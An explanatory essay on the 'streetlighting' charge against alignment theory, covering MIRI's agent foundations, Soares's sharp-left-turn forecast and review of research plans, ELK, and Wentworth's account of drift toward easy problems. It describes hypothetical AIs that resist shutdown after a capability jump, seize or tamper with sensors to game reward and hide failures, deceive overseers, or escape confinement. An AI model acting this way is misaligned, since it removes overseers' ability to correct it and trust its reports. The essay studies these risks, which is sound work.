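# The streetlighting charge against post-MIRI alignment theory

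## What is the streetlighting charge, and which research does it concern?

AI alignment is the research field that tries to get AI systems, especially future ones far more capable than people, to pursue the goals their makers intend. Some alignment researchers accuse others of streetlighting, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, even though the needed answer is probably elsewhere. They mostly accuse people who run experiments on current AI models. A narrower version of the charge is aimed at theorists who build mathematical accounts of agents, goals and learning. Critics suspect these theorists of choosing problems because the mathematics is doable, whether or not the answers would help align a powerful AI.

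The term "streetlighting" comes from a joke about a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight. A policeman helps him look, and after a few minutes asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) used the joke to criticize most of his fellow alignment researchers.

The streetlight joke is at least a century old. The earliest printed version that O'Toole (2013) reports in *Joke* appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924. In it, a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, hunting for a two-dollar bill that he dropped on Atlantic Avenue. People often tell the joke about economists. In *Origins of the lamppost joke*, John Q (2007) found a version in which the searcher is Mullah Nasruddin, a figure of Islamic folklore.

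The philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the story into a criticism of science. In a 1964 book on the methods of the behavioural sciences, he wrote that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoils much of the effort in those sciences. His targets included formal theory. He told the story while arguing that a logic of science matters for what it reveals about how scientists actually reason, whatever its merits as logic. Kaplan also described a related fault, the "law of the instrument", by which a child given a hammer finds that everything needs hitting. That is perhaps closer to the complaint about mathematicians, who already have the tool when they go looking for a problem.

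The same joke can serve as a defence. Noam Chomsky used it simply to describe science, which searches where the light is because it has no other choice. The University of Cambridge's *The drunk and the lamppost* draws a milder moral than Kaplan does, that nobody should choose a research area *just* because the light is better there.

### MIRI and agent foundations

Much of the criticized theory descends from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded in 2000. According to a strategy update (MIRI 2024), the institute first aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on what it later called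 agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explained the purpose of this research with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised chess player that searches the whole tree of possible games. The tree is far too large for any machine to search, but the idea gave later programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built the practical system, since mistakes in that system could be catastrophic. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, whose subjects include decision theory, the learning of human values, and corrigibility,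 meaning an AI's readiness to let people correct it.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the fullest informal account of the programme. It begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It stands outside the world it acts on, and it is uncomputable, so it is larger than any world it considers. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. It can also reason about and change itself, and the standard theory starts to fail there.

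One of their examples is an agent that knows its own source code, cares only about money, and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. It ought to take the 10. Now let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", and suppose that a proof of *P* exists. The agent finds it and takes the 5. The first half of *P* is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this. Löb's theorem, written □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P* with □ for "provable", then implies that *P* itself is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent proves *P* and takes the $5.

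A sceptic could see this as just what the charge describes, a puzzle that can be solved with logic but is far removed from any existing AI. Demski and Garrabrant see it as a symptom of a more general problem. An agent that models itself must somehow weigh actions it won't take, and they knew of no satisfactory theory of how it should do so.

MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. By December 2020 Soares, then the institute's head, judged that this push had "largely failed". Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale, and in 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication first. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) praised the team's work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that such research would yield significant results in time. Abram Demski (2024) wrote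 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he would carry on independently, working on when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep its safety-relevant properties.

### The later programmes

By then other foundational programmes had grown up outside MIRI's own agenda, some of them with its money.

- The learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI has supported, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that learn, with provable guarantees about how well they do even in worlds too complicated for them to model exactly.
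- Wentworth's work on natural abstractions starts from the conjecture that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts, because the world itself determines which concepts are useful. If that is right, people might learn to recognise those concepts inside an AI.
- Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses algebraic geometry to describe learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, and some alignment researchers hope to learn from the theory how training shapes them.
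- Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, describes the least information a system must keep about the past in order to predict a process as well as possible. Researchers have used it to work out what structure to look for inside trained networks.

The two texts people most often cite for the charge are Wentworth's essay and a 2022 survey of research plans by Soares. Both mainly criticize other kinds of alignment work and partly exempt the theorists. The version aimed at mathematics comes mainly from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher.

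### The hard core of alignment

A critic who accuses researchers of searching in the wrong place needs some idea of where the right place is. These critics point to the difficulty of directing a highly capable AI at a chosen goal and keeping it directed there as its abilities grow, though they differ on the details. The best-known account is Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to work in situations far outside its training but its alignment does not.

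His central analogy is evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on their genes, whether directly or through relatives. It gave them hunger and a taste for sex, which served that purpose well enough among apes. Then humans learned to reason in general, and they reached the moon without generations of selection for rocketry. They also came to understand genetic fitness but did not adopt it as their aim, as their invention of birth control shows.

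Soares thinks the same will happen with AI, and gives a reason beyond the analogy. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that improves at all tends to become generally competent. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards what its designers wanted. A system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down, so growing competence works against whatever deference its makers trained into it. He imagines a company that successfully trains an AI, in games and simulations, to follow goals stated in English and to let operators switch it off. When the AI later becomes generally capable, it still thinks clearly in the new situation but no longer accepts being shut down.

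This is a forecast, and it relies heavily on a single historical case. Natural selection had neither foresight nor the goal of making humans care about fitness, whereas developers can look for the problem and adjust their training. Soares grants that this gives people a better chance than evolution had, but he doubts that it is enough. He also says that success at training models to answer moral questions would be little evidence against his view, and he admits that he expects few further warnings before it is too late. That makes the forecast hard to test in advance. A reader who rejects it will place the main difficulty elsewhere and may disagree about which research is looking in the wrong place.

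The diamond problem, a simpler and more concrete version of the difficulty, is to build an AI that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example is meant to set other problems aside. Diamond is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, so there is no dispute about values to settle, and the AI need not accept correction. Even so, Soares wrote in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that "we have basically no idea how to do this".

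The 2014 agenda already contained a version of the problem, and Soares and Fallenstein showed where the obvious approaches fail. If the designers reward the AI whenever its sensors report diamond, a very capable agent does best by seizing control of the sensors. So the goal has to refer to the world, not to the reports. But the AI's model of the world may be a huge computer program with nothing in it labeled "carbon atom", and someone has to find the atoms. If the AI later replaces its atomic physics with quantum physics, the goal still has to refer to diamond. Soares and Fallenstein called the task of finding what a goal's terms refer to inside a world-model "ontology identification".

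### Three claims inside the charge

People who make the streetlighting charge may be making any of three claims. The *selection claim* is that researchers choose problems, or that problems survive in the field, because they are tractable. The *bearing claim* is that solving those problems would not help with the hard core of alignment. The *pace claim*, which is weaker, is that the work does bear on the hard core but will take far too long.

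Suppose a car will not start, its owner has to catch a ferry at noon, and a neighbour comes over to help. She tests the battery because a battery tester is the only tool she owns. The battery is flat, she jump-starts the car, and the owner makes the ferry. The selection claim is true of her and the other two are false. Now suppose she listens to the engine, concludes that the fuel pump has failed, and replaces it by ten o'clock, but the fault was in the ignition. She did not pick the easy job and she was not slow, but her work did not bear on the problem. Finally, if the pump is at fault but replacing it takes her until six in the evening, only the pace claim is true.

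A full charge of streetlighting combines the selection claim and the bearing claim. The man in Copley Square chose where to search because of the light, and his two-dollar bill was not there. The pace claim is a different complaint, since anyone who makes it accepts that the search is in the right place. MIRI's stated reason for parting with its theorists was a complaint about pace.

Evidence for the selection claim has to come from a programme's history, specifically from what its researchers wanted to know before they had results and whether they switched to an easier question when the proofs stalled. An open preference for tractable problems is not enough to establish the claim. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they limited their agenda to problems that "admit immediate progress", and that reliable agent design offered more of these than their other two challenges. Reliable agent design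 also fills more of the document than the other two combined. But they also required, among other things, that the work serve alignment in particular and that nobody could safely leave it to an AI. Almost every scientist gives tractability some weight, so the selection claim has force only if tractability decided which problems were chosen. Even then, the bearing claim would not follow, because, as Wentworth himself notes, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

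The bearing claim needs a different kind of test. Soares applies it when he asks whether a proposal would address the hard problem "if it succeeded by its own lights". We can assume that a programme's researchers prove every theorem they hope for, then ask whether someone could now aim an AI at diamond, or at least identify a previously missing step towards doing so. The assumptions behind the theorems matter because a guarantee that holds only for an agent outside its world, such as AIXI, may leave out the hard part. Elegant results and satisfied funders are not evidence for or against the bearing claim.

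The evidence for the pace claim is a comparison of how fast the theory and AI are each advancing. Soares guessed in 2022 that research of this kind would take a century at the previous decade's pace. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take for AI to have general, human-level abilities, and the median forecast was nine years. Both figures are guesses, and either rate can change. Soares allowed that fifty people might manage what three to six could not, and Demski, on leaving MIRI, was interested in using AI to speed up safety research. A long halt in AI development, which MIRI now campaigns for, would also give the theorists more time.

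## What did Soares say the various plans miss, and where did he place the theorists?

In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would help with the sharp left turn if it achieved its own goals. He concluded that most would not. He rated mathematical theory comparatively well, so his post gives critics of the theorists less support than they might expect.

### Truthful AI

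Soares begins with a proposal to train AIs to be truthful, which he discusses with an imaginary version of one of its advocates, Owen Cotton-Barratt. Developers could ask a truthful AI whether it was planning to deceive them and, if so, how to fix that before the problem grew.

Soares agrees that an AI that stayed truthful after a sharp left turn would be an enormous advance, comparable to an AI that reliably made diamond. Either would mean that someone had learned how to keep a very capable system directed at one chosen thing. But truth is harder to define than diamond. A definition has to cover how the AI communicates with its operators, what the operators come to believe, which translations of the AI's alien concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what the AI may honestly leave out. So the proposal contains the whole diamond problem, with a harder concept. It would make progress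 only if truthfulness were for some reason more likely than other goals to survive the left turn, and Soares had seen no argument for that in Cotton-Barratt's writing.

Soares's test also requires, though he does not say so, that a plan supply some of the means to its goal. If the only question were "would this help if it succeeded?", truthful AI would pass, since an AI that stayed truthful at any level of ability would be most of a solution. Soares fails the plan because it names the result without any idea of how to get there.

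Two people who had worked on the truthful AI paper replied, and neither claimed that it did this. The main author of its appendix on alignment wrote that the paper offered no new way of making AIs truthful, and had argued only that the hard parts of truthfulness and alignment are similar. A co-author denied having missed the point, but admitted choosing not to work on the hard part because it seemed too slippery to tackle directly and there were other useful problems the co-author could make progress on. This defence is close to the selection claim.

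### Eliciting latent knowledge

Soares next considers eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The AI may be able to tell that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video cannot. ARC wants to train a "reporter", an extra component that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

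However, people can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One translates what the AI knows, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the video looks normal. The difficulty is getting training to produce the translator.

In Soares's version of the plan, developers train the reporter alongside the AI, and the reporter alerts them as soon as the AI starts to contemplate deception. A third system uses this information to expose the bad behaviour to gradient descent, which removes it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each in the direction that reduces its errors.

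Soares's first objection is that the AI's newest abilities might not come from gradient descent. Human technology built up in our culture, not in our genes, and an AI might similarly pick up a great deal outside its training. Developers might then be unable to correct it quickly with further training. He also doubts that the reporter would keep up. He compares this to scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout their evolution. By the time primates appear, the tools can more or less decode the visual cortex and show what an animal is picturing. Then the animals invent language and begin to reason about topology, and the tools are suddenly of little use.

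If the reporter kept up, it would have to understand the mind of a very capable alien, which would probably make it very capable too. Developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own left turn, which is the truthful AI problem again. Soares concluded that ELK assumes abilities come mostly from slow gradient descent, and so assumes away the hard problem.

Christiano replied that this was too vague for him to use. He said ARC aims to update the reporter with every step of gradient descent, rather than have a second AI study the first from outside. The researchers therefore ask how, given a good reporter before a step, they could find a good one after it. He had also considered other ways an AI could gain abilities, and some posed real problems, but none looked fatal to him. Another researcher on the project added that ELK was never meant to catch deception by asking the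 AI about it, since an AI might not know it was being deceptive. The researchers wanted answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to judge whether an action would have good consequences.

The objection about culture still partly applies. A reporter that tracks every step of gradient descent must also follow whatever the AI learns by other means. Christiano agreed that it must, but he knew of no argument that this was harder than the problem ARC was already working on. Soares gave no specific example where it would be harder.

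### Attacking the problem and routing around it

Other plans try to avoid the hard problem. Eric Drexler proposed splitting AI into many narrow services, none of which would pursue goals of its own in the wider world. People could use these services to make the world safe without relying on a single dangerous system. Soares expected that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one with enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. But he thought even people who disagreed with that prediction could accept that the plan avoids the hard problem.

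Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, asked why Wentworth's work on natural abstractions counted as an attack on the problem when Drexler's related proposal, a language for AI components to use among themselves, did not. Soares answered that Drexler wanted the language to be expressive enough for the components to help people, but not so expressive that they became dangerous. Wentworth wanted to identify the concepts inside an AI that had already become very capable, using a method that would still work when the AI changed how it represented the world. Soares saw this as the first step towards directing such an AI at one of those concepts. So a plan attacks the problem if it deals with an AI that has been through the left turn, and routes around it if it tries to ensure that nobody has to deal with such an AI.

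Soares was glad that some people were looking for a way around the problem, but he objected to the proportions. By his count, nine or more of the approaches assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it, about two might make AI a little safer if somebody else solved it, and four or five could help with some part of it. He compared the field to one full of contingency plans with nobody working on Plan A.

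Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is a borderline case. Soares endorsed it, but he thought it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts in an AI past the left turn, that AI was of a kind that is unusually easy to aim, and people understood it well enough to aim it. He thought the field was pursuing "much lower and more achievable targets". This is the closest the post comes to an accusation of streetlighting, and it is mostly about experimental work.

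In the post, it is Stuart Armstrong, not Soares, who argues against more theory. Armstrong was studying how an AI should extend its goals to situations where its training examples no longer settle what people want. His test case was an image classifier trained on labelled pictures of faces, in which the expression always matched the word written on the face. The classifier then had to notice that the two could differ, as in a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, and that the labels might have referred to either. Armstrong said that, after many years in the area, he and his colleagues had concluded that mathematics, philosophy and modelling had "run their course", perhaps temporarily, and that they expected experiments to produce the next theoretical insights. Soares thought the general idea sounded promising, but that the classifier revealed little about how to aim a very capable AI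 at anything.

### The verdicts on theory

Soares wrote that Wentworth's proposal seemed to be "trying to attack the actual problem". He thought it would directly solve a big part of the problem if it succeeded and its key hypothesis was right, but he did not believe the hypothesis, at least in the form the plan needs. He thought it slightly more likely that interpretability would succeed so wildly that people could understand and aim one of the first highly capable AIs, and he considered both very unlikely. He still wanted people to try. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such agendas that were different enough not to fail together, he would start to think the odds were favourable.

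Soares placed Kosoy, whose programme aims at a mathematical theory of learning agents, and Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, among those "trying to tackle the hard problems". They had identified aspects of cognition that nobody understands well. If their research achieved its own goals, Soares expected to know more about how to aim minds in general, including minds that had been through a left turn.

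Someone who says this cannot also be making the bearing claim, that the work would not help even if it succeeded. Soares doubted that it would succeed in time, and his estimate of a century is a pace claim. He did add that the parts of the problem these researchers had taken on were too small, and their progress too slow, to raise humanity's chances by much. A critic could use the smallness of those parts to make a weaker bearing claim, that the theorems would settle only a small part of the problem. But Soares still counted that as a contribution.

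The estimate also depends on how many people do the work. Soares hoped that one person in a group of fifty might find an insight that opens up the whole problem, not that ten times as many people would finish in a tenth of the time. He has argued elsewhere that strong alignment researchers do not "stack", because each new one tends to pursue a new direction instead of speeding up the others. He has also described an imaginary project of 1,000 person-years. Large teams can share 900 of those years, but the other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that extra people cannot shorten. On these assumptions, adding theorists would increase the chances of a breakthrough but do little to speed up a known line of work.

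In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares, the theorists' employer, had described alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, about as hard as others that people have solved. He complained that hardly anyone was working on the central part, so his pessimism about theory was partly about staffing.

This verdict may give a defender of theory only limited support. Soares warned that he would be especially brief about Kosoy and Garrabrant, and he gave no detailed account of how their results would help anyone aim an AI. He also had a stake in the answer, since MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help with the problem if it succeeded. He disclosed this and said it was no coincidence, because the institute chose whom to fund on the same grounds. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the favorable verdict came from someone who already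 believed in the theorists.

Soares also did not endorse everything that theorists hope to deliver. In a footnote to the earlier post, he called it "silly" to seek provable safety guarantees for highly capable AI. He valued the theory because it might make people less confused about minds. One theorist who commented on the July post wanted credit for designing an agent that provably would not try to kill everyone, if its designers set one parameter high enough, and that would eventually reach at least human-level intelligence. The proof assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation. The commenter thought the philosophical work was done and regarded both issues as problems for computer science. Demski and Garrabrant's account of agents that are smaller than their world suggests that the assumption about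 hypotheses, at least, is more than a technicality.

Several researchers complained that Soares had misdescribed them. The imaginary Wentworth in his post says that he now works mainly on a description of human values and only occasionally on natural abstractions. The real Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on describing human values. He was working on how abstractions come to be represented inside minds and machines, and wanted theorems that would carry over to new kinds of system. So Soares was wrong to write that almost nobody was spending much time on one of the few approaches he thought might help. Another commenter said it would be embarrassing to publish a post that criticised imaginary paraphrases of people without quoting what they had written. Soares had warned readers that the dialogues might be unfair, and had shown only a few of them to the people concerned.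 Only the exchange with Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman uses their own words, at their request.

The corrections undermine Soares's descriptions of the people more than his classification of their plans. The researchers working on truthful AI agreed that they had not been trying to solve the hard problem, but objected to his treating their work as a failed attempt to solve it.

### Must researchers be able to state the problem concretely?

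Christiano's reply went beyond ELK to how anyone should choose alignment problems. He recommended working on the hardest difficulties that people can describe concretely, even if no single one is the whole problem. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about the hard part that had had little contact with experiments or formal reasoning and might be too imprecise to guide research. ARC's own practice was to write down specific ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as reasoning validly through longer chains of deduction or continuing to learn by trial and error after its release. ARC then asked whether a given alignment method would extend along with those abilities.

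Wentworth objected that this assumes stating the problem concretely is not itself the hard part. If it is, work on the parts that are already clear will reach the rest very slowly, if ever. He thought that researchers keep meeting similar obstacles in different plans long before anyone can define what the obstacles have in common, and that finding the definition is often the real work. Ignoring the resemblance until then would be like saying we have no idea whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial has reported.

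Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that a person could give examples of the difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, not that it had to be "formal". He would have accepted "sharp left turn" as a name for a common pattern if researchers had watched many approaches fail because of it. But he said the existing approaches failed for more basic reasons, which people could already describe. He compared himself to a cryptographer who improves key exchange so that nobody can secretly intercept two correspondents' messages, only for a sceptic to object that this misses the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. Wentworth called this a good reply and said he basically accepted it.

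His original point is still the best argument in the thread for agent foundations. If nobody knows how to state the hard part of alignment, someone has to try, and the attempt will look unproductive for a long time. Another participant warned that researchers could spend forever trying to define a problem that does not exist. Wentworth replied that they would have two chances to find out. They need to notice a recurring pattern before they start, and trying to formalise it will often reveal that the pattern was not what they thought.

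Some of MIRI's theory meets Christiano's standard. For example, the agent that proves it should take $5 instead of $10 is a specific agent with a specific fault that anyone can check. The sharp left turn meets it less well, because Soares describes what happens before and after the turn but says little about what changes inside the AI, which a proposed solution would have to address.

### How much depends on the sharp left turn?

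Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Soares that his own plans did little about a sharp left turn. He thought one unlikely, and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he did expect. He wanted to strengthen human oversight of training as far as possible, so that people could find problems in both an AI's behaviour and its reasoning. He also questioned whether all highly capable systems end up thinking in much the same way. If there are several ways for a system to become capable, better oversight might lead training to a safer one. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had paired with Shah in one of the dialogues, gave Soares perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

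Quintin Pope attacked the analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through how they learn and what they find rewarding, and each person then acquired values from experience. Pope thought that training an AI is much more like this individual learning, of which there are billions of examples, whereas humans evolved only once. People's values also seem fairly stable as their power grows. Someone who loves dogs, for example, would be very unlikely to wipe them out after becoming immensely powerful. One reply was that human learning turns out well because evolution had already set up the brain's reward system. AI developers would have to find an equivalent, and their search for it might look a lot like evolution.

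Another commenter questioned the part of the analogy that Soares's case against ELK depends on. The human leap looks sudden partly because genes can pass on so little of what animals learn, and culture removed that restriction. The commenter saw no clear counterpart to that restriction in how developers train language models, and so no reason to expect the same kind of leap.

A later review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also sets out the opposite forecast, that alignment will generalise further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how much people will supervise them. If so, the two camps may partly be predicting the behaviour of different kinds of system. The review's author tries to reconcile the two sides and ends up mostly pessimistic.

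Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability with no left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds in advance. The theorists are trying to produce such an understanding, so their work might show that the problem he wants them to solve does not exist.

Soares's verdicts depend on the sharp left turn to very different degrees. Truthful AI fails with or without it, because the plan never included a method. The case against ELK depends on it almost entirely. If AIs gain abilities gradually, through training that people can follow, a reporter has a chance to keep up and developers have time to correct the problems it finds. Drexler's plan also looks much better if narrow systems stay useful and no general system suddenly overtakes them.

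The left turn matters mainly to how the theorists' work compares with other work. Someone who thinks the left turn is unlikely can still agree that understanding how minds come to have goals would help. But if training and oversight can keep pace with an AI's abilities, that person has much less reason to prefer a theory that may take a century over experiments on existing systems.

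## How does Wentworth explain a drift toward easy problems, and does it apply to theorists?

In December 2024, Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* tried to explain why most alignment researchers had settled on easy problems. Wentworth assumes that they had, and refers readers to Soares's review of research plans and a series of his own earlier posts for the arguments, because answering every researcher's defence of their work would take hundreds of pages. He apologises to the researchers he criticises and admits that he is being unfair to them. The essay therefore explains streetlighting but gives little reason to believe that it is common. The explanation is still worth testing, because if it is right, it may also apply to the theorists whom Wentworth mostly exempts.

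### Why people with results stay

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, fresh from computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), sees why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue opposing sides of a question so that a person can judge it more easily. After a few months he has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Neither has done anything foolish. It is very hard to measure how much a piece of research helps humanity survive, but easy to see whether someone is producing results.

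Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 20% of the people on the hard problem stay with it, compared with 80% of those on the easy one. After three years, 50 × 0.2³ = 0.4 people remain on the hard problem and 50 × 0.8³ = 25.6 on the easy one, a ratio of 1 to 64. The result would be the same whichever problem were more valuable.

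This version exaggerates the drift because it leaves out newcomers. If 50 people start on each problem every year, the hard problem settles at 50/(1 − 0.2) = 62.5 people and the easy one at 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250, so the hard problem keeps a fifth of the field. But only 12.5 of its 62.5 people have been there for a year or more, compared with 200 of the 250 on the easy problem. If newcomers instead split between the problems in the same proportions as the people already in the field, the ratio keeps quadrupling every year. The outcome depends heavily on how newcomers choose, which is why Wentworth cares so much about recruitment and which ideas become popular.

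The retention rates could also be wrong. One commenter on the essay claimed that alignment researchers earn respect for pointing out an important new difficulty. If so, Alice could write up what she learned about ELK, and her few months would count as a success.

### AI companies

Wentworth thinks that AI companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive called Sam, who wants to win the race to human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two prominent thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Paul's view, read generously, sometimes permits racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through the company is even friendlier to racing than Paul's own. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Christiano.

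*What just happened?*, a history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, gives the story some support. Christiano had predicted that AI would advance more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and that it might come from existing methods without new insight into intelligence. The author thinks Christiano was right. But when Christiano went to work at OpenAI, people took his success as evidence for the company's strategy too, and he did not publicly correct them. Christiano and others had also proposed ways to supervise very capable AIs, including debate. According to the history, their engineering work soon had little to do with these proposals and consisted largely of training models on human feedback. The author sees little in it that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done differently.

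In this account the researchers supplied the justifications themselves, so no executive had to choose between rival theories. The author also has a stake in the comparison, and hopes to use agent foundations to align AIs built from ordinary neural networks. This kind of selection probably matters less for theorists, because a theorem about ideal agents does little to improve a company's products or justify a race.

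### Flinching

Selection acts on people who have already chosen a problem, but Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from hard problems without outside pressure. His example is Carol, who starts work on ELK and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could then detect that anything was wrong, so nobody could learn from the failure or train the AI to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders whether there is a way to manage without reliable sensors, which Wentworth regards as her first thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

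She justifies her choice afterwards. She might add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it. She might also say that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that her work is for near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as if it is.

Wentworth adds that anyone who flinches will find a new excuse when argued out of the old one. This makes his account very hard to refute. A bad reason for choosing a problem confirms it, and even a good reason may seem to, because a clever person would come up with good reasons. The only way to tell the two cases apart is to judge the reasons on their merits, which Wentworth declined to do in the essay.

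The commenter who thought people earn respect for finding difficulties doubted that flinching happens much. Another replied that it certainly does, and that five years earlier researchers had said openly that the real problems were too hard and they had to eat. The sceptic then argued that people may cling to their own projects but have less reason to reject a valid argument against someone else's. So if whole lines of research were plainly useless, Wentworth should be able to convince researchers who work on other things, and the sceptic was fairly sure he could not.

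Benson-Tilsen answered that a flinch can distort a person's more general beliefs. Someone attached to the idea of securely confining an AI may decide that no AI could be clever enough to escape. That person will then also miss what is wrong with a plan to release AIs in stages and recall any that misbehave. This may well happen, but if it explains every failure to persuade, the sceptic's test is no use either.

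Theorists should worry most about Carol's first excuse, because adding an assumption is a normal way to get a proof. For example, the safety proof that a commenter offered Soares depends on an assumption about which worlds the agent considers. A theorist who makes such an assumption may be flinching or taking the problem in stages. One sign of which it is is whether they later come back to remove the assumption.

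Simplifying can even be a way to avoid flinching. In 2015 Soares said MIRI's research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. The diamond problem is simplified in this way but still includes the difficulty of aiming an AI, whereas Carol's assumption that the sensors are reliable removes the difficulty itself.

### Recruitment and the exemption for ILIAD

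Wentworth blames recruitment for the number of Carols. He believes that most newcomers in recent years came through university effective altruism clubs. They are mostly science and engineering undergraduates from fairly ordinary universities, and he thinks they lack the skill to make a start on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a "physics postdoc", but would not require the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He says physicists who understand the hard problems tend to "see footholds" at once, and he would like them to form a community largely separate from the current field.

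Wentworth's example is ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment research first held in 2024. Most people there did not seem likely to flinch from hard problems, because they saw ways to tackle them. Selection was not driving them out either, because many were making progress. Wentworth adds that he does not think theorists are the only people who ever make progress.

But Bob was making progress too. He had results, could see how to get more, and had no reason to leave, so neither selection nor flinching distinguishes him from a physicist at ILIAD. Wentworth distinguishes them because he thinks the physicist is working on a core problem and Bob is not. Wentworth may be right, but his account of selection and flinching doesn't support that judgement about whose work bears on alignment.

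Theorems are also tangible outputs. A theorist can prove one in a few months and list it in a grant application, and other mathematicians can check it. Another theorist, in Alice's position, might spend the same months trying to work out what it means for an AI to have a goal, and finish with a better understanding of why the question is unanswered. If theorists stay or leave at the invented rates above, then after three years there will be 64 people proving theorems about well-posed questions for each person still trying to formulate the question precisely. A visitor to their conference would meet productive people who saw routes forward, as Wentworth did at ILIAD.

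Theorists arguably face less of this pressure. Funders who cannot follow the mathematics may not be impressed by a theorem, and experiments are an easier way to get quick recognition. People who do theory anyway may care unusually strongly about the problem, but they may also just enjoy mathematics and choose problems to suit their taste. A separate community for theorists would help if the present field rewards the wrong things, but their work would mostly be judged by people who share that taste.

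The footholds are ambiguous for a similar reason. Someone who has spent ten years on statistical physics will see a way into any problem that looks like statistical physics. Sometimes the resemblance is real and the training pays off, but the training can also make them see a foothold that isn't there, like Kaplan's child with a hammer, who thinks everything needs pounding.

### Would the work still matter later?

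Wentworth's best reply to this comes from an exchange on another topic with Leo Gao, an alignment researcher. Gao agreed that most work on current methods is streetlighting, but objected to dismissing the entire field. He compared Wentworth to the older language researchers who insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and had made no progress towards real understanding. Those researchers had good grounds, since the networks often failed at simple reasoning, but the networks turned out to be a big advance. Gao also reckoned that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, contribute nothing to general AI, which has advanced alarmingly fast anyway. A field with bad incentives and a lot of bad work can still produce some good work.

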